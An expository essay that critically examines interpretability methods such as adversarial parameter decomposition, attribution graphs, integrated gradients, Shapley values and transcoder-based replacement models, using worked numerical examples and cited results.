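| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random removals, by comparison, give a divergence of about 0.24. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is standard, a divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model typically gives the original model's likely tokens about 44 per cent of their original probability. At 40.2, the output has almost nothing in common with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that some removals of supposedly unimportant pieces change the output drastically, so the decomposition fails their condition as stated.

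Training against an adversary still helped. Without it, the optimiser could find removals that left the model predicting worse than chance.

### Why not demand complete robustness?

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should survive every possible removal. A network may contain many more circuits than neurons, they argue, so circuits that aren't in use on an input still add a little noise to the computation. The noise is normally harmless because it mostly cancels out, but an adversary can choose which parts of it to keep.

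Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, at random. Their total is typically about 1 in either direction. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, about 5,000 positive ones remain and add 50. This changes the output completely, although each circuit has little effect on its own. Under a test that requires complete robustness, all 10,000 circuits would therefore count as important.

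To limit this, the researchers make the adversary use the same r for every text in a batch when they evaluate the decomposition. An r that exploits noise in one text is unlikely to do much harm in the others, while a real flaw in the decomposition should affect many. The table above uses batches of 128 texts, so noise in a single text can't explain the failure at 320 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition's robustness by the removals that someone might want to make. For instance, a developer might remove the pieces that a model uses for biology and expect its answers on other subjects to stay the same. If the removals that break the decomposition are so finely tuned that nobody would make them by accident, the failure may not matter in practice. They admit that this answer isn't fully satisfying. The standard also depends on the purpose, so a decomposition could be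 robust enough for editing out biology but not for ruling out some rare behaviour.

### The researchers' own attribution graphs

Despite their argument, Bushnaq and colleagues explain individual outputs with attribution graphs. The nodes are pieces of weight matrices, and the edge from piece c′ to piece c is:

attribution = (direct gradient of c's activation with respect to that of c′) × (activation of c′) × (importance of c′)

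Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls such a graph "a rough approximation" of how strongly the pieces interact. The researchers consider it useful for following the flow of information, but note that gradients can give a wrong estimate of an influence, for example when attention is saturated.

The researchers use these graphs to show what the stricter test changes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of pieces that preserves this prediction. The search kept 6 pieces when the test only removed everything else, and 150 when the prediction also had to survive random and adversarial removals.

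| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed to random degrees | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths that are easy to interpret. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. The same six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, so an adversary can make the prediction fail by choosing which of those parts to keep.

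Bushnaq and colleagues also take it as a warning sign that small sets often outperform the original model on the task. Their larger set does too, scoring 1.000 against the model's 0.586. This is partly because both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of matching the original model's probability.

A test on the prompt "< u , v", where the model should close the bracket, is more informative because it includes the original model. Removing the relevant attention pieces in one layer from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, but removing the same pieces from the explanation, with everything outside it absent, left the probability at about 1.000. Someone who ran only the second experiment would conclude that the layer's attention was irrelevant. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

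None of this supplies the missing functions. Some pieces depend almost linearly on earlier ones, so the relationship is easy to write down. But an MLP has a layer of neurons between its two matrices, and each neuron can respond nonlinearly to many pieces at once. Attention raises a similar difficulty. The researchers roughly estimated how often pieces in an MLP affect the same neurons at the same time, and found that most pairs interact little. They describe this as encouraging but far from definitive.

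### Larger models

The evidence so far is less encouraging than the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried the approach on one matrix in each of three larger models while testing their own method. They gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

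| Model | Adversarial parameter decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 22% | 57% |

They also removed the pieces that seemed to affect a chosen feature most. With adversarial parameter decomposition, the effect was no more concentrated on that feature than when they removed random pieces.

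This comparison is limited because Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once. They also warn that the penalty on importance usually needs careful tuning for each new model, so poor settings could explain some of the gap. But ignoring pieces with low importance left the scores on the larger models close to chance, even though it greatly improved the scores on their own small model.

The method may also have difficulty with circuits that a model uses nearly all the time, because it distinguishes mechanisms partly by finding inputs that require one but not another. A reply in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

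## Does a high attribution score show that a part matters?

Yu and colleagues claim that a high attribution score doesn't guarantee that a part is necessary or sufficient for a model's output, and a simple example confirms this. Suppose four parts of a model add 4, 3, 3 and 3 to a token's lead over its nearest rival, and a fixed opposing effect subtracts 5. The lead is 13 − 5 = 8, so the model outputs the token. The part that adds 4 has the highest attribution, but removing it leaves a lead of 4 and the same output, so it isn't necessary. If we keep only that part, the lead is 4 − 5 = −1 and the rival wins, so it isn't sufficient.

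Any two of the four parts are enough to keep the token ahead, since even the two smallest give a lead of 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. The token loses only when three parts are missing. The four parts are therefore interchangeable in their effect on which token is chosen, although one has a higher score. A low score doesn't show that a part is dispensable either. If two parts add 10 and 1 and the opposing effect subtracts 10.5, the lead is 0.5, and removing the smaller part makes the rival win.

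The scores better predict the effect of removing a part if we measure the lead instead of the top token. If the contributions add up and no backup part takes over, removing the part that adds 4 lowers the lead by 4, more than removing any other part would.

### Equal scores for opposite gates

In the OR and AND gates, the contributions don't simply add up. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, moves all the inputs together from a baseline x′ to their actual values x and tracks the gradient on the way. With a single baseline, the formula that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give for it amounts to:

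score of input j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ on the straight line from x′ to x

With A = B = 1 and a baseline of 0, both inputs equal α as α rises from 0 to 1. The OR gate's output is min(2α, 1), which rises until α = ½ and is then flat. The gradient for each input is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average is 0.5. The AND gate's output is max(2α − 1, 0), which is flat until α = ½ and then rises. The gradient for each input is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so the average is again 0.5.

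| Gate, with A = B = 1 | Integrated gradients, each input | Local gradient, each input | Fall in output if one input is removed | Is one input sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| AND | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no |

The output rises by 1 in both gates, and the two inputs play the same role. Any method that divides the whole rise between the inputs and gives equal scores to inputs with the same role must therefore give each input 0.5, so it can't distinguish the gates. Shapley values are one example. The local gradient does distinguish the gates, and here it matches the effect of removing an input. But its scores can't be read as shares of the output, because they add up to 0 in the OR gate and 2 in the AND gate.

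An attribution graph can also look the same for an OR gate and an AND gate. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is A + B, so that each edge is 1. Either input alone would activate the feature if its threshold is 0.5, but it takes both if the threshold is 1.5. The edges are the same in both cases because their values don't depend on the feature's threshold. A researcher could look up the threshold in the transcoder, but the graph doesn't show it.

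### Flat gradients

The local gradient of 0 in the OR gate is an example of saturation. The output has levelled off, so a small change to an input does nothing even though a large change to both would. Saturation matters in practice because researchers often use gradients to avoid patching every connection separately. GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Edge attribution patching scores them all with two ordinary runs of the model and one calculation of gradients:

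estimated change in loss = (z′ − z) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input)

Here z is the sending component's output on the clean prompt and z′ is its output on the corrupted one. If the gradient is zero on the clean prompt, the estimate is zero however much z and z′ differ. If the loss is the KL divergence from the model's original output, every estimate is zero, because the divergence is at its minimum before patching and its gradient there is zero.

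Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They then built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small using plain gradients, averaged gradients or actual patching. They scored each circuit on a scale where 0 meant it performed no better than the corrupted model and 1 meant it performed as well as the full model.

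On subject-verb agreement, plain gradients gave completely unfaithful circuits until the circuits reached 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP. On the task of naming a capital's country, averaging gradients raised the circuits' scores by at least 0.2 at every size. But averaging didn't always match actual patching. On the indirect-object task, measured by logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

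The scores from averaged gradients correlated above 0.8 with the actual effects on every task, but their errors were not consistently smaller than those of plain gradients. Plain gradients also ranked the full list of connections more accurately. Averaging did better mainly among the 50 or so connections that matter most for a circuit.

Newer tests suggest that the accuracy of gradient estimates depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and actual patching effects in two robot-control models. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.95. In π0.5, "directional" perturbations had the largest positive estimated effect of any type tested, but their actual effect was negative.

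One suspected cause of error in gradient estimates was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by comparing GPT-2 small with a version trained to work without it. The estimates were no more accurate without layer normalisation, so the main source of error in that model must be something else.

Attention may also make gradient-based attribution scores inaccurate. Each position's attention weights come from scores passed through a function that levels off near 0 and 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, a rise of 4.6 lifts the weight to about 0.50, but the gradient at the starting point predicts only 0.06. This may not matter much for ordinary patches, because patching a whole internal state kept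 90 per cent of its effect when the researchers froze the attention weights.

*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from one layer to the next, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. A correction that used only the curvature at A = B = 1 would not help with the OR gate, because the gate is completely flat there.

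Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the attribution graphs for 20 prompts. They compared each feature's influence on later features, according to the graph, with the measured effect of removing it, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also found that influence along all paths predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did. The scores are therefore a good guide to which features to examine, but they can still be quite wrong about any one feature. The influence scores have no sign, so the correlation covers only the size of the effects.

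### Inhibition and missing features

Influence scores count negative edges as if they were positive, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a part supports the answer. In the acronym graph, the largest input to the "say DAG" feature was negative, so it received a bigger share of the influence than any input that promoted "DAG".

A feature can even have high influence and no net effect. Suppose it raises a token's lead by 3 through one later feature and lowers it by 3 through another. Both paths count towards the feature's influence, but they cancel, so removing the feature leaves the lead unchanged.

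Attribution graphs can also understate a feature's importance when the feature matters because it keeps another feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 3 from its other inputs and −4 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its pre-activation is −1, so it is inactive, and the graph omits it because attribution graphs show only active features by default. Without the Michael Jordan feature, its pre-activation would be 3, so it would be active and the model might decline to answer. The Michael Jordan feature could therefore be necessary for the answer, but the graph would not show this effect.

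Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". The comparison works, but it requires a second prompt and a prior guess, which attribution graphs normally don't require.

Frozen attention hides contributions in a similar way. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph runs directly from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. In simpler models, attention heads find "Sally" because it follows an earlier occurrence of the current word, "Aunt". If Haiku does the same, the earlier "Aunt" is essential to the prediction, but the graph omits its role in directing attention.

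### When a decisive input scores zero

Some of the clearest evidence against reading scores as causal verdicts comes from research on input features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

On the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ is sufficient, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. It is also necessary, because changing x₁ to 0 changes the output to 1.5. The value of x₂ is neither sufficient nor necessary. But x₁ has a Shapley value of 0, while x₂ has a Shapley value of 0.25.

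The Shapley value of x₁ is 0 because it is the mean of two changes in the average output, and these cancel. The average output is 0.75, and fixing x₁ at 1 raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. If x₂ is already fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing x₁ at 1 lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. For x₂, the changes are +0.5 and 0, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models that behave the same way, so the problem isn't limited to tables of discrete values.

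Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such cases are. They call an input variable irrelevant if its value belongs to no abductive explanation (a minimal sufficient set of input values). They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables, on all 16 combinations of values.

| Problem with the Shapley values | Functions with at least one case | Share of all cases |
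|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant input scores 0 | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the first column of figures, which counts a function even if the problem occurs for only one of its 16 inputs. The second column, calculated from their totals, better shows how often a single explanation would mislead. The serious reversals are fairly rare by that measure, but a wrong ranking in one case out of ten is still a lot for a method people use to rank inputs.

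Létoffé and colleagues propose computing Shapley values from sufficiency instead. A set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. They compared the top of their rankings with the top of those from SHAP, the most popular tool for Shapley values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings, which overstates the result for the simplest datasets.

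The corrected scores still don't distinguish the OR gate from the AND gate. Each input scores 0.5 in both, because the set becomes sufficient when the first input is added in the OR gate and when the second is added in the AND gate, whichever inputs those are. In the 4-3-3-3 example, every part scores 0.25. The correction stops irrelevant inputs from getting credit, but a single number per input isn't enough to determine which combinations are sufficient.

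### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

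Two models with one input each show how the proof works. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Near 1, one model computes x and the other computes 2 − x. Both output 1 at x = 1, and we can choose both to output 0 at the baseline. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, so we can't tell from the score whether increasing x would raise or lower the output. We could also give either model any other score by changing its output at the baseline, without changing its behaviour near 1.

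The theorem shows that no test based only on such scores can do better than random guessing in the worst case across a sufficiently rich class of models, such as networks made of piecewise linear functions. The plain gradient does better on one narrow task, reliably detecting whether a small enough change to an input affects the output.

The worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. They recommend defining the question precisely, then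 running the model many times to answer it.

### From inputs to internal graphs

The theorem applies directly if a researcher treats one layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network and scores them with integrated gradients. It doesn't apply in the same way to a single edge in an attribution graph, because each feature's pre-activation in the local replacement model is a weighted sum of its sources. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most attribution methods handle linear models correctly. An edge of 3 therefore means that the target's pre-activation would fall by 3 if the source were switched off and the other sources stayed the same.

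That guarantee holds only while the target stays above its threshold. Take a feature with a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 4.5. Removing a source with an edge of 3 lowers the feature's activity to 1.5, as predicted. Removing a source with an edge of 4 would leave a pre-activation of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off and its activity would fall by 4.5 instead of the predicted 4. A path through several features can cross several thresholds, and these errors can build up, so the score for a whole path predicts the effect of a large change less reliably than the score for one edge.

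The results on Shapley values show only that scores inside a network can mislead, since a network could contain the two-input function above. The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in trained models, because they count every possible function equally and training doesn't pick functions at random. The measured correlations, 0.72 for attribution graphs and up to 0.95 for patching estimates, suggest that scores inside trained models are much better than guesses, but the wrong sign in π0.5 shows that they can still be badly wrong on a particular question.

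### What a contribution score does answer

Someone who uses attribution can reply that these examples test it on a question it isn't meant to answer. The score of 0.5 in both gates correctly divides a rise of 1 between two inputs that rose together, but it doesn't show what would happen if one of them were absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw the same distinction between attribution and causal effect in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that a score has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, the path from it and the treatment of absent inputs, and that researchers should report these choices.

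This also helps explain why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If each method measures something different, then "the most important input" has no single meaning, and the low correlation doesn't show that most of the methods are wrong.

The reply is right about the 4-3-3-3 example. The scores correctly describe how the lead of 8 came about, and someone who knows all four scores, the opposing 5 and that these numbers are added together can work out the result of every removal. The mistake is to judge from the 4 alone whether that part matters.

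But people do draw causal conclusions from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. The example of x₁ above shows that this doesn't follow. Pruning an attribution graph involves a similar step, because researchers discard nodes with low influence before testing what they do. They can use interventions to correct a mistaken edge that remains in the graph, but they are unlikely to recover a necessary feature that was pruned before they saw it.

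## Does the graph describe the original model or its replacement?

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that an attribution graph is exact only for the local replacement model, which matches the original on the prompt it was built for because error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss. The graph also describes the original only if the two models respond alike to internal changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this and found fairly good agreement one layer after a change, but much poorer agreement many layers later.

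### How two models can match on a prompt and still differ

Suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder has learned to compute 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6. The error term is therefore 3, and the local replacement model also outputs 9. The error term stays at 3 when a researcher changes x. If x rises to 4, the original outputs 16, but the local replacement model outputs 8 + 3 = 11. In general:

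gap after a change = (change in the MLP's output) − (change in the transcoder's output)

The size of the error term doesn't appear in this formula, so a small error term doesn't guarantee a small gap. Even a transcoder that makes no errors on its training data can have the wrong mechanism. Suppose two signals in the residual stream, A and B, are equal in every training text. The MLP outputs A, but the transcoder learned to output B. The error term is zero on all of these texts, and the graph shows a strong edge from B and none from A. If a researcher removes A, the MLP's output drops to zero, but the transcoder's output stays the same.

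Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and hope to make it less likely by training on varied text and requiring the transcoder to match the MLP output at every layer, rather than only the model's final output. They can't rule it out, so they check for it afterwards.

### The perturbation tests

For this check, they made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, at a single token position, and followed the effects through the later layers. They tried three kinds of change:

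- adding a feature's encoder vector, the direction it responds to, to the residual stream
- adding a random direction to the residual stream
- changing the activation of an earlier feature

At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the normal run from those of the perturbed run. This gave one vector of changes for the original model and one for the replacement. They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also calculated a normalised squared error, which is also sensitive to the vectors' sizes.

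Ameisen and colleagues consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic of the three. A random direction may have little to do with anything the model normally computes, and the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. The appendix gives a wider range for the largest transcoder, roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 means an angle of 37 degrees. If two vectors at that angle have the same length, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either one. The two figures are therefore consistent with a replacement that initially gets the size of the effect about right and its direction roughly right.

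The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size. The original model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream, but the local replacement model keeps using the number from the original run. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the model divides it by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If a perturbation doubles the stream to (6, 8), the original divides by 10 and gets (0.6, 0.8) again. The replacement still divides by 5 and gets (1.2, 1.6), so it responds to a change that the original cancels out.

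Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, although they reconstruct activations more accurately. Better reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a transcoder has learned the right mechanism.

The test is also lenient in one respect, because the researchers froze attention in both models. Normally, a change inside the original model can alter what its attention heads attend to, and the scores don't measure any disagreement this would cause.

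These results seem to conflict with the many interventions that came out as the graphs predicted, probably in part because those interventions were less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several features at once, used the layers where the effect was largest, and checked only whether other features and outputs went up or down. A graph can pass such a test and still be wrong about the size of the effects. It is more reliable for predicting that suppressing one group of features will weaken another a few layers later than for predicting how much the output will change.

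Errors also build up when researchers replace MLPs with transcoders without adding error terms. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested this in an image classifier. Performance stayed close to normal when the transcoders replaced only late layers, but deteriorated when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

### Error nodes

A reader can't trace the computation back past an error node. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a password-stealing macro, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The graph therefore can't show how the model recognised the request.

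This case is easy to spot because so little of the graph is readable. A graph with a few clear paths and a moderate amount of error is more likely to mislead, because a reader may take the clear paths for the whole mechanism. The completeness and replacement scores measure how much of the influence comes from error nodes. These scores are averages over the graph, so it also helps to look at the error nodes that feed into the features an explanation relies on.

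Error nodes are also constants in the local replacement model, so they can't react to an intervention. The computation they stand for can react in the original model, which is another reason to run interventions there.

A method with small errors on one model may have larger errors on another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that transcoders matched or beat sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but did worse on six layers of Gemma 2.

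### Frozen attention

A graph shows what information attention heads moved but not why they moved it. A reader of the acronym graph could easily conclude that the model doesn't use "National", when the word may help direct attention to the other three words.

A multiple-choice question shows how much an attribution graph can leave out. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph for the answer "B", the main cause is a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these play a crucial role. They suspect that attention uses these features to find the right letter, but they describe much of this account as conjecture.

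One warning sign is a graph that traces the answer straight to an earlier token without explaining why the model chose that token over the alternatives. A researcher can then run the same intervention twice in the original model, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. If suppressing the "National" features has an effect only when attention is free to change, those features act through attention.

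### Features that are too narrow

Transcoders often split one concept into many specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were active on some of them, but none that was active on all twelve. The features tended to be narrower in larger transcoders.

Splitting can make a concept look unimportant. Suppose "during" leads its nearest rival by 2 logits, and the concept is split into six narrow features that each contribute 0.5 to the lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 1.5, so a reader might dismiss all six. Removing them together changes the lead to 2 − 3 = −1, and the rival wins. Splitting can also make the model appear to use different mechanisms on two prompts when it uses one mechanism that the transcoder has divided.

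In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A transcoder might have a feature for American cities that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Someone who reads only the graph for a prompt about New York could conclude that the model doesn't represent New York as an American city.

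Removing related features as a group reveals the first kind of mistake. Comparing graphs across several prompts that should involve the same concept, or across transcoders of different sizes, helps reveal the others.

### Steps merged into one

Cross-layer features shorten a graph by merging repeated steps. This is useful because in many language models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so the model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. A single cross-layer feature can represent all this amplification.

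But the merged steps may do more than amplify. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model has this loop, but to the extent that it does, they consider the cross-layer transcoder unfaithful.

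This is suggestive evidence that cross-layer transcoders learn shortcuts, but it comes from one prompt and compares two replacements rather than comparing either with the original model. The perturbation tests weakly suggest otherwise. If merged steps were the main reason that replacements diverge from the original, single-layer transcoders should match it much better, but their direction scores were broadly similar to those of cross-layer transcoders. Single-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest of them the errors then built up slightly faster.

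Merged steps also complicate interventions. Suppose that in the original model one MLP adds 1 to a direction in the stream, and the next MLP responds by adding another 1. A cross-layer feature can represent both steps by writing 1 at each layer. If a researcher adds both contributions to a running model, the second MLP still responds to the first contribution by adding its own 1, so the total is 3 instead of 2.

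Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers, but this also blocks any further effects inside that range. To check whether a graph has skipped a step, a reader can compare it with a single-layer graph for the same prompt, then suppress the suspected middle step in the original model.

### Pruning and grouping

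The default pruning settings reduce the number of edges in a graph about 500-fold. This can remove many small effects that matter together. In the three examples for which Ameisen and colleagues plot individual features, relatively few features have low influence in the graph but a large effect when removed. But a reader of a pruned graph can't tell whether such a feature is missing. Loosening the threshold shows whether the main paths stay the same, and removing the discarded features from the original model shows whether they mattered.

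*DifFRACT*, which traces features in image generators, is better at recording what it leaves out. When it stops following a branch, it adds most of the missing contributions to a node for truncation errors, which is separate from the transcoder's errors. A reader can therefore tell whether the graph is incomplete because the transcoder failed or because the search stopped.

*DifFRACT* also has to combine each feature's nodes across many positions in an image, because a graph for an image feature typically has over 10,000 nodes before this step. Combining the nodes preserves their total contribution but can hide cancellations. If a feature contributes 3 at one position and −3 at another, the combined node has an edge weight of 0.

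The last step, grouping features by hand, depends most on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure whether their groups are coherent and leave readers to judge. Their group for Michael Jordan, for instance, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Including it may be reasonable, since the group is meant to reflect the feature's role on that prompt, but this flexibility makes it easy to choose groups that fit a preferred explanation.

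Labels can also be wrong. Arithmetic features are unusually easy to check because researchers can test them on every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought, from text examples alone, that a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Their first label wrongly predicts that the feature would be active for 7 + 8. Mistakes like this are probably more common for features that researchers can't check so thoroughly, such as those related to refusal.

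To avoid grouping features in a way that favours the proposed explanation, researchers can ask a second person who doesn't know the explanation to group them. They can also test the members of a group separately. In ten of *DifFRACT*'s experiments, annotators compared images from before and after an intervention without knowing which was which. This guards against bias in judging the results, but not in choosing the features.

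The interventions in *DifFRACT* run almost entirely on the original model, with a transcoder replacing only the MLP that contains the changed feature. The transcoders cover 16 of the generator's 57 blocks, and each graph explains one feature rather than the finished image. So if changing the feature alters the image as expected, the effect has passed through dozens of blocks that the graph doesn't describe.

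### Making attention traceable

Graphs could include the reasons for attention if researchers traced pairs of features. An attention head decides how much one position draws from another by computing a score from the residual streams at both. Each stream is a sum of features, apart from errors and the original token vectors, so with normalisation frozen the score splits into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j

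Here aᵢ is the activation of a feature at the position receiving information, bⱼ is the activation of a feature at a position the information might come from, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that depends on the head. For example, when Haiku predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt", a feature for "Aunt" might have activation 2 there, and a feature for "follows Aunt" might have activation 3 at the earlier "Sally". If their weight is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The ordinary graph leaves out this link between the two features.

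Tracing attention through feature interactions is difficult because there are so many pairs of features. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that several heads may perform one function together, so examining them separately could be misleading. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic took up the tracing problem in 2025.

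A more drastic option is to replace attention as well. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes transcoders for all of GPT-2's attention layers, with about 10 to 20 features active per token for the parts that determine where the model attends. Replacing attention makes more of the model readable, but it also adds places where the replacement can differ from the original.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They give every attention connection a gate that is either open or closed, then continue training the model to use as few connections as possible:

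minimise the expected number of open connections, subject to loss ≤ τ

They set the limit τ slightly above the original model's loss, at 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Afterwards, GPT-2 used only 0.22 per cent of its attention connections and OLMo 0.44 per cent. On average, a head in GPT-2 had far fewer than one open connection per token. The circuits for the tasks they tested needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

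In attribution graphs for the retrained models, fewer heads contribute to each edge, so researchers can identify which ones are responsible. But these graphs describe the retrained model, and further training could have changed how it reaches its answers, even though it has nearly the same loss as the original and does about as well on a range of benchmarks. For anyone who wants to understand the original, this is another form of the replacement problem. It matters less to a developer who is willing to deploy the retrained model.

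Full decomposition has become less central to Anthropic's work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

### Tracing through the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid transcoders by tracing through the model's own MLP neurons. The usual objection is that neurons respond to too many unrelated things and that a circuit would need too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong values as neurons. They used the numbers in the MLP's final output, whereas this paper uses the activations inside the MLP, before its second weight matrix mixes them. This change made circuits about 100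 times smaller.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should continue with "have" instead of "has". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 new pairs. Let m be the lead of the right verb form. Their two measures are:

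faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

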